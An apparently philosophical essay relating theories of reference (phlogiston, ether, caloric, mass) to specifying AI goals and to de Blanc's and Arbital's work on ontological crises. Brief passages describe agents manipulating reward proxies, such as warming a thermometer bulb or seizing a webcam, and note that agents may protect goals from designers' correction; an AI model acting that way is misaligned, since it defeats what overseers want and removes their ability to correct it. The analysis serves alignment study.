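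Alasti keeps the reference of "dephlogisticated air" constant by distinguishing what words refer to from what a speaker uses them to refer to. Suppose someone sees a man under arrest behaving wildly and says, "The murderer of Smith is insane." If the man is innocent, the speaker has still referred to him, although the words refer to the real murderer. Similarly, Priestley could have used "dephlogisticated air" to refer to oxygen even though the phrase itself referred to nothing. On this view, his reports about breathing the gas are evidence of what he communicated, but they don't change the semantics of the phrase.

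### Partial failure and a descriptive repair

McLeish extended Field's idea of partial denotation. She suggested that a term such as "dephlogisticated air" partly referred and partly failed to refer, and that the grounds for saying only that it referred are about as good as the grounds for saying only that it didn't. Thorsteinsson thinks this makes the semantics deeply confused.

Partial failure of reference may be a confused notion in semantics, but it causes less trouble for an agent than partial reference to two things. Suppose that on one reading the goal is to add oxygen, and on the other the goal term refers to nothing. Every outcome scores the same on the second reading, so the agent adds oxygen, which is better on the first. With "mass", by contrast, the options were ranked differently on the two readings.

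Thorsteinsson prefers to keep Kitcher's varied reference potentials and use them to fill in a description theory of scientific terms. This can answer the charge of hindsight only if the chemists themselves relied on those descriptions. There is some evidence that they had such descriptions. Seifert, Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *Reference, Natural Kinds, and Elements*, find that eighteenth-century chemists usually introduced a colourless gas by describing how to make it and at least one distinctive property that others could observe. They often did this before naming the gas or proposing a theory of its composition. If the first description was too vague, they added more properties.

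"The air that comes from heated red calx and makes a candle burn vigorously" is a description of this sort. It fits oxygen, and Priestley had this description by August 1774, so we can select it without hindsight. Chemists on both sides could also check whether they had the same gas. According to Seifert and colleagues, some of them used "dephlogisticated air" interchangeably with the rival names for oxygen, even though "dephlogisticated" had no counterpart in Lavoisier's chemistry.

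This is better evidence for continuity than Kitcher's guesses about individual intentions, but it also makes his division less necessary. If chemists shared a practical description of the gas, most uses of the phrase could refer to oxygen through that description, though its uses in explaining what phlogiston does would still be a problem.

### Removing phlogiston by adding oxygen

The agent's instruction, "remove phlogiston from the air", uses the word "phlogiston" on its own. Kitcher's best examples concern the longer phrase "dephlogisticated air", which can refer to oxygen even if "phlogiston" refers to nothing. To apply his account to the agent's goal, we have to interpret the whole instruction.

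Suppose the designer has breathed Priestley's gas, shows the agent a jar of it, and tells the agent to remove the phlogiston from the air in a sickroom. The best explanation of this instruction is that the designer wants the air to be more like the gas in the jar. The agent should therefore make the air richer in oxygen, which is the opposite of what it would do on the crude causal reading.

Kitcher's reading gives the agent the right direction but no stopping point. Removing all the phlogiston would mean filling the room with pure oxygen, which has nearly five times as much oxygen as ordinary air. Clothes and bedding burn fiercely in it, and breathing it for more than about a day can damage the lungs. Priestley suspected that it might suit the sick better than the healthy, who might "live out too fast" in it, as a candle burns out too fast.

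A chemist who wanted to settle the dispute with Lavoisier might give the agent the same instruction, to remove phlogiston from the air, in order to isolate phlogiston and weigh it. This use is descriptive, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing and the agent should report that there is nothing to collect. Two agents given identical instructions would then have different goals.

### What counts as a use, and who interprets it

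The designer's instruction is the easiest to treat as a use in Kitcher's sense, because a person produced it for reasons that other people can try to work out. If the agent intends to use the term as its designer did, its later uses are conformist and refer to whatever the designer referred to.

A training example can be a baptism, as when someone shows the agent a jar and labels it "good air". With thousands of jars and several labellers, the label gets a varied reference potential. One labeller may judge the air by how well a candle burns in it and another by how long a mouse survives in it, and both may assume they are labelling the same thing. Kitcher could give each use of the label its own referent, but an agent that learns a single scoring rule from all the labels does not keep those referents separate. It may learn a compromise that none of the labellers had in mind.

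A step in the agent's own plan is harder to interpret. Suppose it writes, "Phlogiston still high; open another jar." If a chemist had written this, the principle of humanity would lead us to assume that the chemist cared about the air. But the agent may have learned only to increase the shrinkage in the nitrous air test. Then the best explanation of the step might mention only the test reading, and "phlogiston" would refer to something about that reading. The principle of humanity works for Priestley because he was human, and we can't assume it works as well for a machine.

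The choice of interpreter also matters more for an AI system than it does in history, because an agent that misinterprets its instruction will act on the mistake, while a historian who misinterprets Priestley does not change what happened in his laboratory. If two readings explain the designer's words about equally well, the agent must not choose one just because it is easier to satisfy.

Even a correct interpretation of Priestley's terms may not be enough to show that what he said was true. Bishop and Stich grant, for the sake of argument, that his use of "dephlogisticated air" stood in Kitcher's relation to oxygen, and that oxygen supports burning better than common air. They deny that this alone shows that Priestley was right when he said that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air. Kitcher would also have to show that his relation, out of the many that philosophers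 have proposed, is the one that connects words to truth. Similarly, a designer who showed that a term in an agent's instruction stood in Kitcher's relation to oxygen would still have to show that adding oxygen would fulfil the instruction.

Designers could remove some of the guesswork by recording which of Kitcher's two soliloquies applies. A designer in 1775 could have done so by adding one sentence: "If there turns out to be no phlogiston, make the air more like the gas in this jar."

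## Causal and descriptive accounts combined, 1980–2026

In 1775 the phlogiston theory was working well. Chemists used it to predict how metals and their calxes would behave, and Priestley's methods did freshen stale air. In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the history of science does not support inferring from such success that a theory's central terms refer to something. Several philosophers answered him by combining the causal theory of reference with the description theory.

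### Successful theories with empty terms

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) attacks a form of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true and that their central terms refer. Realists often say that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan replies by listing a dozen theories, including those of phlogiston and caloric, that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing.

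Laudan's main example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light waves as air carries sound. They used it to explain reflection, refraction and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory even led to the surprising but correct prediction that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot at its centre. Laudan also gives examples of unsuccessful theories whose central terms did refer. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of the eighteenth century did so badly that most chemists gave it up. A designer in 1840 who chose the terms for a system's goals by how successful their theories were would have trusted "ether" more than "atom".

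Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms referred, there were half a dozen whose terms did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that it is unclear where this ratio comes from or how to count theories. It also describes a survey in which Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and classed only 15 per cent as abandoned. But some of the theories that scientists still accept may yet be replaced.

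Another reply, from the philosopher Peter Lewis, is that success can be a good test of truth even if most successful theories are false, because true theories may be rare. Suppose that only 20 theories in 1,000 are true, that all the true ones succeed, and that 5 per cent of the false ones do. Then 69 theories succeed, and 49 of them are false. Success still raises the chance that a theory is true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. This may satisfy a realist who wants to defend the test, but a designer who has to take a goal term from a successful theory needs to know how likely that theory is to be true, which in this example is 29 per cent. The term should be more likely to refer than the theory is to be true, since a false theory can have terms that refer, but nobody knows how much more likely.

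### A causal role and the properties behind it

Laudan's list would not threaten realism on the crude causal account that made "phlogiston" refer to oxygen, because hardly any term could then fail to refer. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, points out that this would make realism trivial, since realists would be claiming only that something had prompted scientists to use their words. Cummiskey proposes that the metaphors behind a theory should limit what its terms can refer to. A term refers if later research finds something roughly like what its metaphor implies. The result depends heavily on how close the likeness must be. Energy and entropy both pass from hot bodies to cold ones somewhat as a fluid would, yet Cummiskey counts "caloric" among the terms that fail.

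Proposals of this kind belong to causal descriptivism, the view that a term refers to what plays a stated causal role and has the properties needed to play it. Nola's repair of 1980 was an early version. The philosopher Stathis Psillos gave the best-known one in a 1999 book, and Rivat reconstructs it as three conditions:

1. Scientists use the term for whatever causes certain observed phenomena.
2. The referent fits the theory's core causal description, which covers only what a thing must be like to play that causal role.
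3. The core description captures properties that make the referent the kind of thing it is, and that the theory's explanation cannot do without.

"Phlogiston" fails the second condition for the same reason it failed on Nola's account: nothing leaves a burning body in the way the theory requires. Psillos argues that "ether" passes because the electromagnetic field fills the ether's role of carrying light waves and holding their energy on the way. He concludes that nineteenth-century physicists who wrote about the ether were referring to the field. They also believed that the ether was mechanical and made of some kind of matter, but he leaves these beliefs out of the core description.

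In a combined account, it is hard to decide how much the description should include, because nothing will fit a description that is too detailed and almost anything will fit one that is too general. In *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012), Psillos no longer requires the description to give the properties that define the kind. According to Hao, Psillos now relies on scientists to associate enough information with a term to single out its referent, but not so much that the next theory will overturn it. Hao doubts that scientists are this careful, since early researchers associated a definite position and momentum with the electron as firmly as they did its charge.

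### Was caloric doing any work?

Psillos argues that the caloric theory did not owe its successes to the claim that heat is a material substance, and he does not try to find a referent for "caloric". For each successful prediction, he identifies the assumptions that scientists needed to derive it and gives credit only to those.

For example, Newton's calculation of the speed of sound gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0 °C, but the true speed is about 331. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for heat to escape, so the compressed air warms up and pushes back harder. Accounting for this effect multiplies Newton's figure by about 1.18 and removes the error. Laplace's calculation assumes that compression warms air, but it works whether or not heat is a fluid.

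Laplace thought that compression squeezes caloric out of its latent form into its sensible one. Whether caloric was idle therefore depends on whether we examine the reasoning he used or a weaker version that would have been enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Vickers and Mario Alai give a hypothesis no credit if it contributes only by implying a weaker one that would have been enough, whereas Timothy Lyons wants to credit whatever scientists actually used. Cañas proposes to settle the dispute over caloric by assessing how well each side reconstructs what Black and Lavoisier wrote about the materiality of heat.

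Even if Psillos is right and physicists can drop the word "caloric", an agent whose goal is to keep caloric in the room still needs something to replace caloric in that goal.

### Essential properties chosen afterwards

In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, Stanford (2003) objects that philosophers can use present-day physics to choose the core description. If we already know that the electromagnetic field exists and that no material ether does, we can easily decide that being material was never essential to the ether.

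James Clerk Maxwell, Antoine Lavoisier and August Weismann each considered what a thing would need to be like to play a particular causal role, and each was wrong. Maxwell, the leading ether theorist of his time, ended his treatise on electricity and magnetism by insisting that energy passing between two bodies must reside in some material medium on the way. Lavoisier wrote that it was difficult to make sense of the phenomena of heat without "a real, material substance". In the 1890s Weismann, a German biologist, argued that a growing embryo must divide up its hereditary material and give different parts to different cells, since otherwise the cells could not develop differently. In fact nearly all the cells receive the same genes and use different ones.

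Psillos replies that we can find out which parts of a theory produced its successes without looking at its successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns. Einstein accepted Newton's explanation that the pull of the other planets causes 531 arcseconds of this turning per century, and he could see that this part of Newton's theory was sound without relying on his own theory. So such a judgement is possible, at least where the calculation is explicit. But Maxwell also made his judgement about the ether without looking at its successor, and he was wrong.

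Leading experts can be wrong about which parts of a goal term's description are essential, so a designer who relies on their judgment may not protect the term. Lavoisier would have marked "substance" as essential to the description of heat. Because heat is not a substance, the goal term of the agent with the stove would then have referred to nothing.

### Leaving the inner cause blank

The account that Stanford developed with Kitcher in 2000 does not require anyone to specify which theoretical properties fix a term's reference. Under this account, which we applied to the jars of good air, the term refers to the inner constitution that all the samples share and no foil has. The account is still a hybrid, because the samples provide the causal contact and "the inner constitution that causes these properties" is a description. But speakers can use that description without knowing what the constitution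 is, and later scientists can identify it.

The method works less well for quantities. Suppose a designer tries to teach an agent "caloric" with a kettle, some embers and a warm hand as samples, and a block of ice and a cold stone as foils. The listed properties are that the samples feel warm and make a thermometer rise. Molecular motion in the samples helps to cause both properties, but the rule does not select it because the foils' molecules also move, though less. The rule suits kinds, which a thing either belongs to or does not, whereas caloric was supposed to be in every body to some degree.

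Stanford objects to accounts that secure reference by ignoring what the old theory said. One of his targets is Kitcher's treatment of Priestley, on which Priestley's words refer to oxygen exactly where their reference does not depend on the phlogiston theory. Realists want a reason to trust what current theories say about the world, and a word that refers in spite of its theory gives them none. This problem matters less to the designer of an AI system. If the agent's goal is to add oxygen to a sickroom, the designer can be wrong about why oxygen helps, as long as the term picks out oxygen and the agent can recognise it.

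### Judging a term before its theory falls

Historians lose nothing by deciding a century later that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. But the designer of an AI agent has to choose a goal term while scientists still accept the old theory, and the agent will act on that choice from the start. If Bostrom is right that agents have a reason to protect their goals, the designer may be unable to correct the choice later.

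This rules out some accounts that are usable in history. Cummiskey's test depends on what later research finds. Hao describes a 2024 proposal by Iikawa and Sasaki that a term refers to whatever fits the core description a future theory will give it, provided that theory can explain why some earlier descriptions picked out the same thing. A designer in 1775 could not have relied on either account to decide whether to use the word "phlogiston".

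In 2025 Rivat proposed a test scientists can apply while a theory is still in use. They first work out the range of conditions over which the theory's predictions are accurate. Under this test, a term can refer only to something they can specify within that range, and only the parts of the description that belong to the range help fix the referent.

Rivat's main example is the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and a few bounced back. Rutherford inferred that each atom has a compact, heavy charge at its centre. The particles' energy limited how close they could get to it. For gold, the limit was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, roughly four times the radius that physicists now give the gold nucleus. The experiments therefore supported describing the nucleus as small, heavy and charged, but they could not show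 whether it was a point or had parts. On Rivat's account, "nucleus" referred because that description fixed its referent, and the idea of a point played no part.

Physicists can sometimes estimate where a theory will fail before they have anything to replace it with. They do this by treating it as an effective theory, one that explicitly includes the limits of its own accuracy. Rivat illustrates the method with Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate g. Someone who suspects that the law fails at great heights can write

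acceleration = −g (1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …)

Here z is the height, z₀ is the unknown scale at which the law breaks down, and a₁, a₂ and so on are unknown numbers. Gravity is about 0.3 per cent weaker ten kilometres up than on the ground. If we assume that a₁ is about 1 in size, z₀ is about 3,200 km. The relevant scale is the earth's radius, 6,370 km, so the estimate is wrong by only a factor of two, and it does not require Newton's theory of gravity. Near the ground, the extra terms are tiny whatever causes them, so Rivat expects a better theory to leave the description there, and therefore the reference, almost unchanged.

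Rivat disagrees with Psillos about the ether. Its fine mechanical structure was supposed to exist at scales nobody could test, so even in Maxwell's time physicists had no good reason to think "ether" referred. They did have good evidence that light behaves like a wave over larger distances.

"Phlogiston" also fails to refer. Chemists knew that burning involves an exchange of something, but their experiments had not established the direction of the exchange. Rivat says they could have referred to a "principle of combustion" if they had left the direction open.

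"Principle of combustion" would have been a dangerous term to put in the agent's goal, because an agent told to remove the principle of combustion from the air would remove the oxygen, just as it would on the crude causal reading of "phlogiston". The warning about the direction is valuable, but to use it the designer has to change the verb "remove" as well as the noun "phlogiston", or run more experiments before giving any instruction.

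Rivat's test also takes the core description as given. "Ether" fails the test if it means a mechanical medium with a molecular structure, but it may pass if it means whatever carries light waves over large distances. Rivat uses the standard interpretation of each theory, which leaves less room for choosing the description with hindsight. Some room remains, because Psillos could say that he merely disagrees about which interpretation is standard.

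### Describing how to build the apparatus

Hao agrees that Rivat's approach works for most terms that survived a change of theory, but points out that it can't account for Priestley's reference to oxygen when he pointed at his jar of gas. Priestley thought the gas was good to breathe because it could take up phlogiston from the lungs, an explanation that isn't accurate in any range of conditions.

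Hao's own account requires the causal description to be exactly true. The first part of the description gives the causal properties through which scientists detect the thing, and the second explains how to build the apparatus and under what conditions to use it. Scientists know how they built their equipment, even if they don't know how a later theory will define the limits of their own theory. For Priestley's gas, the first part is the candle's vigorous flame, and the second is the recipe with red calx, which chemists can still follow to obtain oxygen.

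The second part allows "electron" to keep its reference. An early cloud chamber, in which charged particles leave trails of droplets, seemed to show electrons moving along definite paths. According to quantum mechanics, a particle's position and momentum cannot both be exact. But if a droplet locates a fast electron to within a tenth of a millimetre, its momentum need be uncertain by only about one part in a billion. Hao therefore holds that electrons do have definite paths at the level of detail the chamber can show. The general claim that electrons have definite paths is false, but the claim that they have them in a chamber built like this remains true after the change of theory.

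A cautious description could make a term's reference too narrow. If all the first cloud chambers were in the northern hemisphere, the description might include that fact, and "electron" might then seem to refer only to northern electrons. Hao replies that the description helps scientists pick out the referent but does not become part of the term's meaning. Once they have fixed the reference, the word refers to electrons everywhere, including in conditions its first users never tested. Hao's view also avoids the odd result of Nola's account, in which nobody could discover that a thing lacks the power they used to name it.

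Some terms enter science before there is any apparatus to detect what they refer to. The American physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, and experiments gave the first evidence of them a few years later. Hao treats the early uses as pure descriptions, which refer to something only if it fits them exactly. An agent told in 1964 to count quarks would have had a goal of the kind Lewis described. Its goal would have become more robust only if its designer had updated the instruction after the experiments.

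A designer gets less warning from Hao's account than from Rivat's. Priestley could check that his instructions for making the gas worked, but he could not check in the same way that burning bodies release phlogiston. On Hao's account, "phlogiston" fails to refer because nothing has the causal properties that chemists attributed to it, and we know this from later chemistry. Hao does use the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty's distinction between detection and auxiliary properties, which a designer could apply in advance. Detection properties connect a thing causally to the instruments, while auxiliary properties are the others the theory attributes to it. A goal stated in terms of detection properties is safer, though someone still has to decide which properties those are. Early physicists, for example, would have included an electron's definite position.

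### The mass goal inside and outside the tested range

Suppose a designer in 1850 wants to tell an agent to increase the mass of a 1 kg body, and first applies Rivat's test to "mass". Newton's mechanics has been accurate wherever anyone has checked it, but the designer allows for an error at high speeds by writing

momentum = mass × velocity × (1 + a₁(v/v₀)² + …)

The correction has no term linear in v/v₀ because it should not depend on the body's direction of motion. Suppose observations have confirmed Newton's formula to one part in a thousand at speeds of up to 500 kilometres per second. If a₁ is about 1 in size, v₀ must be at least 16,000 kilometres per second. The true scale is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

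Within the tested range, "mass" passes the test. A later theory might use the word for the constant in this formula or for momentum divided by velocity, but at these speeds the two can't differ by more than a gram for a 1 kg body. The designer therefore knows in advance that bolting on a 10-gram plate is better than speeding the body up within the range, whichever quantity physicists later call mass. The designer is being too cautious, because at 500 kilometres per second rest mass and relativistic mass differ by only about 1.4 milligrams. The test gave the designer something like a margin of error for the goal half a century before relativity.

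Suppose the agent acquires an accelerator that can bring the body to 60 per cent of the speed of light. Rivat advises assuming that a theory's terms fail to refer in unexplored conditions until there is evidence to the contrary. That rule is sensible for deciding what to believe, but the agent has to compare the accelerator with the plate, and it cannot score the accelerator using a term that has no referent. If the agent treats a missing score as the worst possible one, it will not use the accelerator. The designer would probably want this result, but it depends on a further rule about caution that does not follow from anything about reference.

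Evidence against Newtonian mechanics does not settle how the agent should continue to use "mass" either. Relativity extends the range of accurate predictions to 60 per cent of the speed of light and beyond, but it contains two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, that agree with Newtonian mass at low speeds. Rivat's test shows that "mass" was safe to use within the old range, but it gives the agent no reason to choose one of these quantities over the other.

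The designer might therefore forbid the agent to move the body faster than 500 kilometres per second. The agent could obey this limit and still use the sealed box of circling weights, because the box stays where it is. Applying the limit to every part of the body would be too strict, because the innermost electrons of a gold atom already move at more than half the speed of light. A limit on the speed of anything the agent sets in motion would work better.

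This assumes the designer knew that speed might matter. Newton's law of gravitation gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, which suggests that the law fails somewhere, but his laws of motion give no sign that high speeds are special. A designer who had listed only size, distance and temperature would have placed no limit on the accelerator. If the agent instead treated every untested condition as out of range, whether or not it was listed, every irrelevant detail of the old experiments would become a restriction. Hao can allow a description of the first cloud chambers to include the northern hemisphere because it does not affect the reference of "electron", but the same detail in a limit on the agent's actions would stop it from working in the southern hemisphere.

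## Translating an AI's goal into a new world model, 2011–2020

A designer who cannot foresee which conditions will matter could give the agent a procedure for translating its goal, instead of a list of limits on what it may do. De Blanc proposed such a procedure in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), and other AI researchers have since added ideas. Most of them did not discuss philosophers' theories of reference, so the comparisons below with those theories are interpretations.

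### A temperature goal without atoms

De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its designers can state that goal easily, because in the agent's ontology the movement of atoms determines temperature. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Its utility function still requires a description of moving atoms, which the agent can no longer supply.

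This is an ontological crisis, and de Blanc says the agent must resolve it before it can make plans. The entry *Ontological Crisis* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, also applies the term to people. Its example is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith have become obsolete or even nonsensical.

Designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the agent changes its theory. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximise the numbers in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that designers care about what the agent does to the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy, which the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, an agent that had to keep a thermometer at 20 °C could let the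 room freeze and warm the bulb with a candle.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The agent has the same possible actions and observations in the old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁.

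The utility function U gives a number to every state of O₀, but the agent now needs numbers for the states of O₁. De Blanc therefore constructs a map φ (phi) that takes each new state to a set of probabilities over old states. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U":

(U∘φ)(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) U(x)

Here y is a new state and x runs over the old ones. If φ gives a new state a 0.7 probability of matching an old state worth 1 and a 0.3 probability of matching one worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7.

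To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent should be able to translate the starting state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The two models should also predict similar observations for corresponding states.

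No pair of maps will achieve this perfectly unless the models have the same structure, so the method needs a measure of error. De Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit if P gives an outcome probability 1 and Q gives it ½. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P.

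Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be tables of the probabilities with which action x leads from one state to another in the two models, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of the probabilities of each observation in each state. Each column of a table is one distribution, and the divergence between two tables is the sum over their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

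The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. This follows de Blanc's prose description. His printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which makes the table sizes incompatible.

jimrandomh (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, opened a discussion of the paper on LessWrong. One reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" when so many philosophical problems remained. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different result if P and Q change places. The lack of symmetry matters less than it seems, because the whole sum stays the same if the two models change places along with the two maps. The philosophical complaint is harder to answer, and de Blanc himself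 described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. It found several different local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. The best gave this φ, in which each column shows how one new cell corresponds to the old ones:

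| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the two corridors match because the agent can see them. The middle cell of the new corridor corresponds about equally to the two middle cells of the old one. The original goal assigned a utility of 1 to cell 4 of the old corridor and 0 to the others, so the translated goal assigns 1 to cell 5 of the new corridor and 0 to the others. The agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc thought it should.

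The simulation is less accurate away from the ends. In the new model, an agent that steps right from cell 2 arrives in cell 3. If it translates its position into the old model, takes a step right in that model, and translates back, de Blanc's maps give cell 3 a probability of 28 per cent and cell 4 a probability of 72 per cent. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because each old cell covers more of the corridor than a new one.

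De Blanc did not try a goal in the middle of the corridor, but his table gives the result, because each row is also the translated utility function for the goal of standing in that row's old cell. If the goal is to stand in the third of the four old cells, the translated utilities are (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent moves to the fourth of the five new cells. If the goal is to stand in the second old cell, the agent stays in the second new cell.

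In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the cell next to the right end. In the new corridor these descriptions pick out different cells, much as Newton's principles about mass no longer picked out a single quantity after relativity. φ gives more weight to the second description, which may be wrong. If the designer chose the goal by counting cells from a door on the left to a charging socket, the socket is in the third cell, and the agent will stop one cell past it.

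### Lewis's near fit with a measure of nearness

De Blanc's method most resembles Lewis's account of theoretical terms. Both depend only on structure, because de Blanc requires φ to ignore the labels on the two models' states. The sum of divergences provides the measure of nearness that Lewis's near fit lacked. The split in the column for new cell 3 also looks a little like Field's partial denotation, though Field's account has no probabilities.

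Unlike Kripke's theory, the method does not use the history of a goal, and this can leave the translation undetermined. Imagine a ring of four cells that all look alike, where the agent can step only clockwise or anticlockwise. Any rotation of the ring preserves its structure, so the method cannot distinguish a map that sends cell 1 to itself from one that sends it to cell 3. If the agent had been told to stay in cell 1, the method could not determine which cell the designer meant, even if the designer had stood in that cell and said "here".

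Phlogiston is an easier case than we might expect. A simple phlogiston model could have two states: air with much phlogiston and air with little. Candles move the air towards the first state, plants move it back, and the nitrous air test distinguishes the two. A modern model with oxygen-poor and oxygen-rich air has the same structure. The map matches oxygen-rich air with air that has little phlogiston, so an agent told to remove phlogiston adds oxygen. This avoids the fatal mistake of the crude causal reading because the map translates whole states of the air without assigning "phlogiston" a referent.

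The method has difficulty with states that the old model could not express. Air that contains plenty of oxygen and some carbon monoxide passes the nitrous air test, so φ matches it with good air and the agent values it just as highly. Adding a mouse as a second sensor does not fix this. If the old model gives zero probability to a mouse dying in air where a candle burns, then observing a burning candle and a dead mouse makes the sum of divergences infinite for every φ, and the method cannot select one. If the old model gives the observation some tiny probability, φ will favour the old state that makes it least unlikely, which does not show whether the air is safe to breathe.

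U∘φ is always an average of old utilities, so no new state can score higher than the best old state or lower than the worst. An agent that discovers a danger much worse than anything its designers imagined can't give it a correspondingly low score.

The translation of "mass" would depend on which actions the agent can take. A fast-moving body resists a push along its path more than a push from the side, and neither push gives the mass found by weighing the body at rest. The method adds up the errors over all the available actions, so an agent with many ways of pushing bodies might translate "mass" differently from one with many ways of weighing them. Listing the same action twice would count its errors twice. The same problem arose when we tried to decide what "caloric" referred to by counting the claims that energy and entropy satisfy.

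Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, applies philosophy of science to the problem and argues that it is several problems of different difficulty. In the easiest cases, the goal can be translated using a bridge law, which connects a concept in one theory to a concept in the other. The hardest cases are changes between theories that are incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense. Pärnpuu thinks that neither logical analysis nor more data is enough for these, and that the agent has to understand the theories behind the concepts.

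Our example goals suggest that how hard a goal is to translate depends on the goal and the agent's options at least as much as on the kind of theory change. Pärnpuu gives the molecular theory of heat as a case where bridge laws work well, and the change from Newtonian to relativistic physics as an incommensurable one. But the agent told to increase a body's mass can bolt on iron without deciding between rest mass and relativistic mass, while the agent told to keep caloric in a leaky room goes wrong whether it translates caloric as energy or as entropy.

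### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems to have an exact definition, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The article gives the agent unlimited computing power to set aside practical obstacles.

The designers may still not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since even quarks might have parts. They may also be unable to find diamond in the agent's model. AIXI, for example, considers every computer program that could predict its sensor readings, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in an arbitrary program. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could seize control of its webcam to show itself those pictures.

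Arbital therefore restricts the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, as a physicist of 1900 might have described it. Carbon atoms are then basic objects in every hypothesis, and the agent can count those with the right four neighbours. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

When AIXI-atomic sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because it has no hypothesis in which they do. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do.

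This is a serious objection to the picture of an agent that changes its ontology and then looks for a translation. If the agent's hypotheses and utility function both use the same ontology, it never has to abandon that ontology, provided it can use it to build a good enough model of its observations. A caloric agent of this kind could explain the heat from drilling a cannon by positing a hidden reservoir that releases caloric whenever the drill turns. Its utility function would remain well defined, so it would not face a crisis, but it would try to take control of a reservoir that does not exist.

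De Blanc's agent can avoid this if its hypotheses include other ontologies. He suggests that programmers might specify the utility function for one ontology and have software translate it to all the others before they switch the agent on. But the programmers would need to describe all of these ontologies in advance, and the right one might not be among them.

According to Arbital, AIXI-atomic behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but gives the same score to every universe made of them. Both agents act only for the sake of universes in which carbon is fundamental. The goal of keeping caloric in the room had the same result on a strict reading of Lewis's definition.

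This behaviour also casts doubt on a list of outcomes that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong drew up in 2011 and Pärnpuu reprints. Armstrong rated the danger as low if an ontological crisis scrambles a utility function so badly that the AI can no longer influence its value. He rated it highest if the crisis leaves the old goal recognisable but adds a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change. The low rating holds only if the AI is certain that it has no influence. An AI that gives a small probability to some strange universe in which it does have influence may act on that possibility alone.

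Common sense suggests that the agent should instead identify a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and count those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. Kripke and Putnam's theory does describe the desired result, because on their view "carbon" referred to such atoms all along. One proposed method, also causal, would have the agent search its model for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It would run into the qua problem, because cameras and jewellers also cause pictures of diamonds.

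Arbital's example of carbon-14, a form of carbon with two extra neutrons, shows that rebinding can also involve a decision about values. Carbon-14 makes the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, and chemists would call it carbon. But it is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so a designer who wanted diamonds to last might not count it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which parts of a mind it has.

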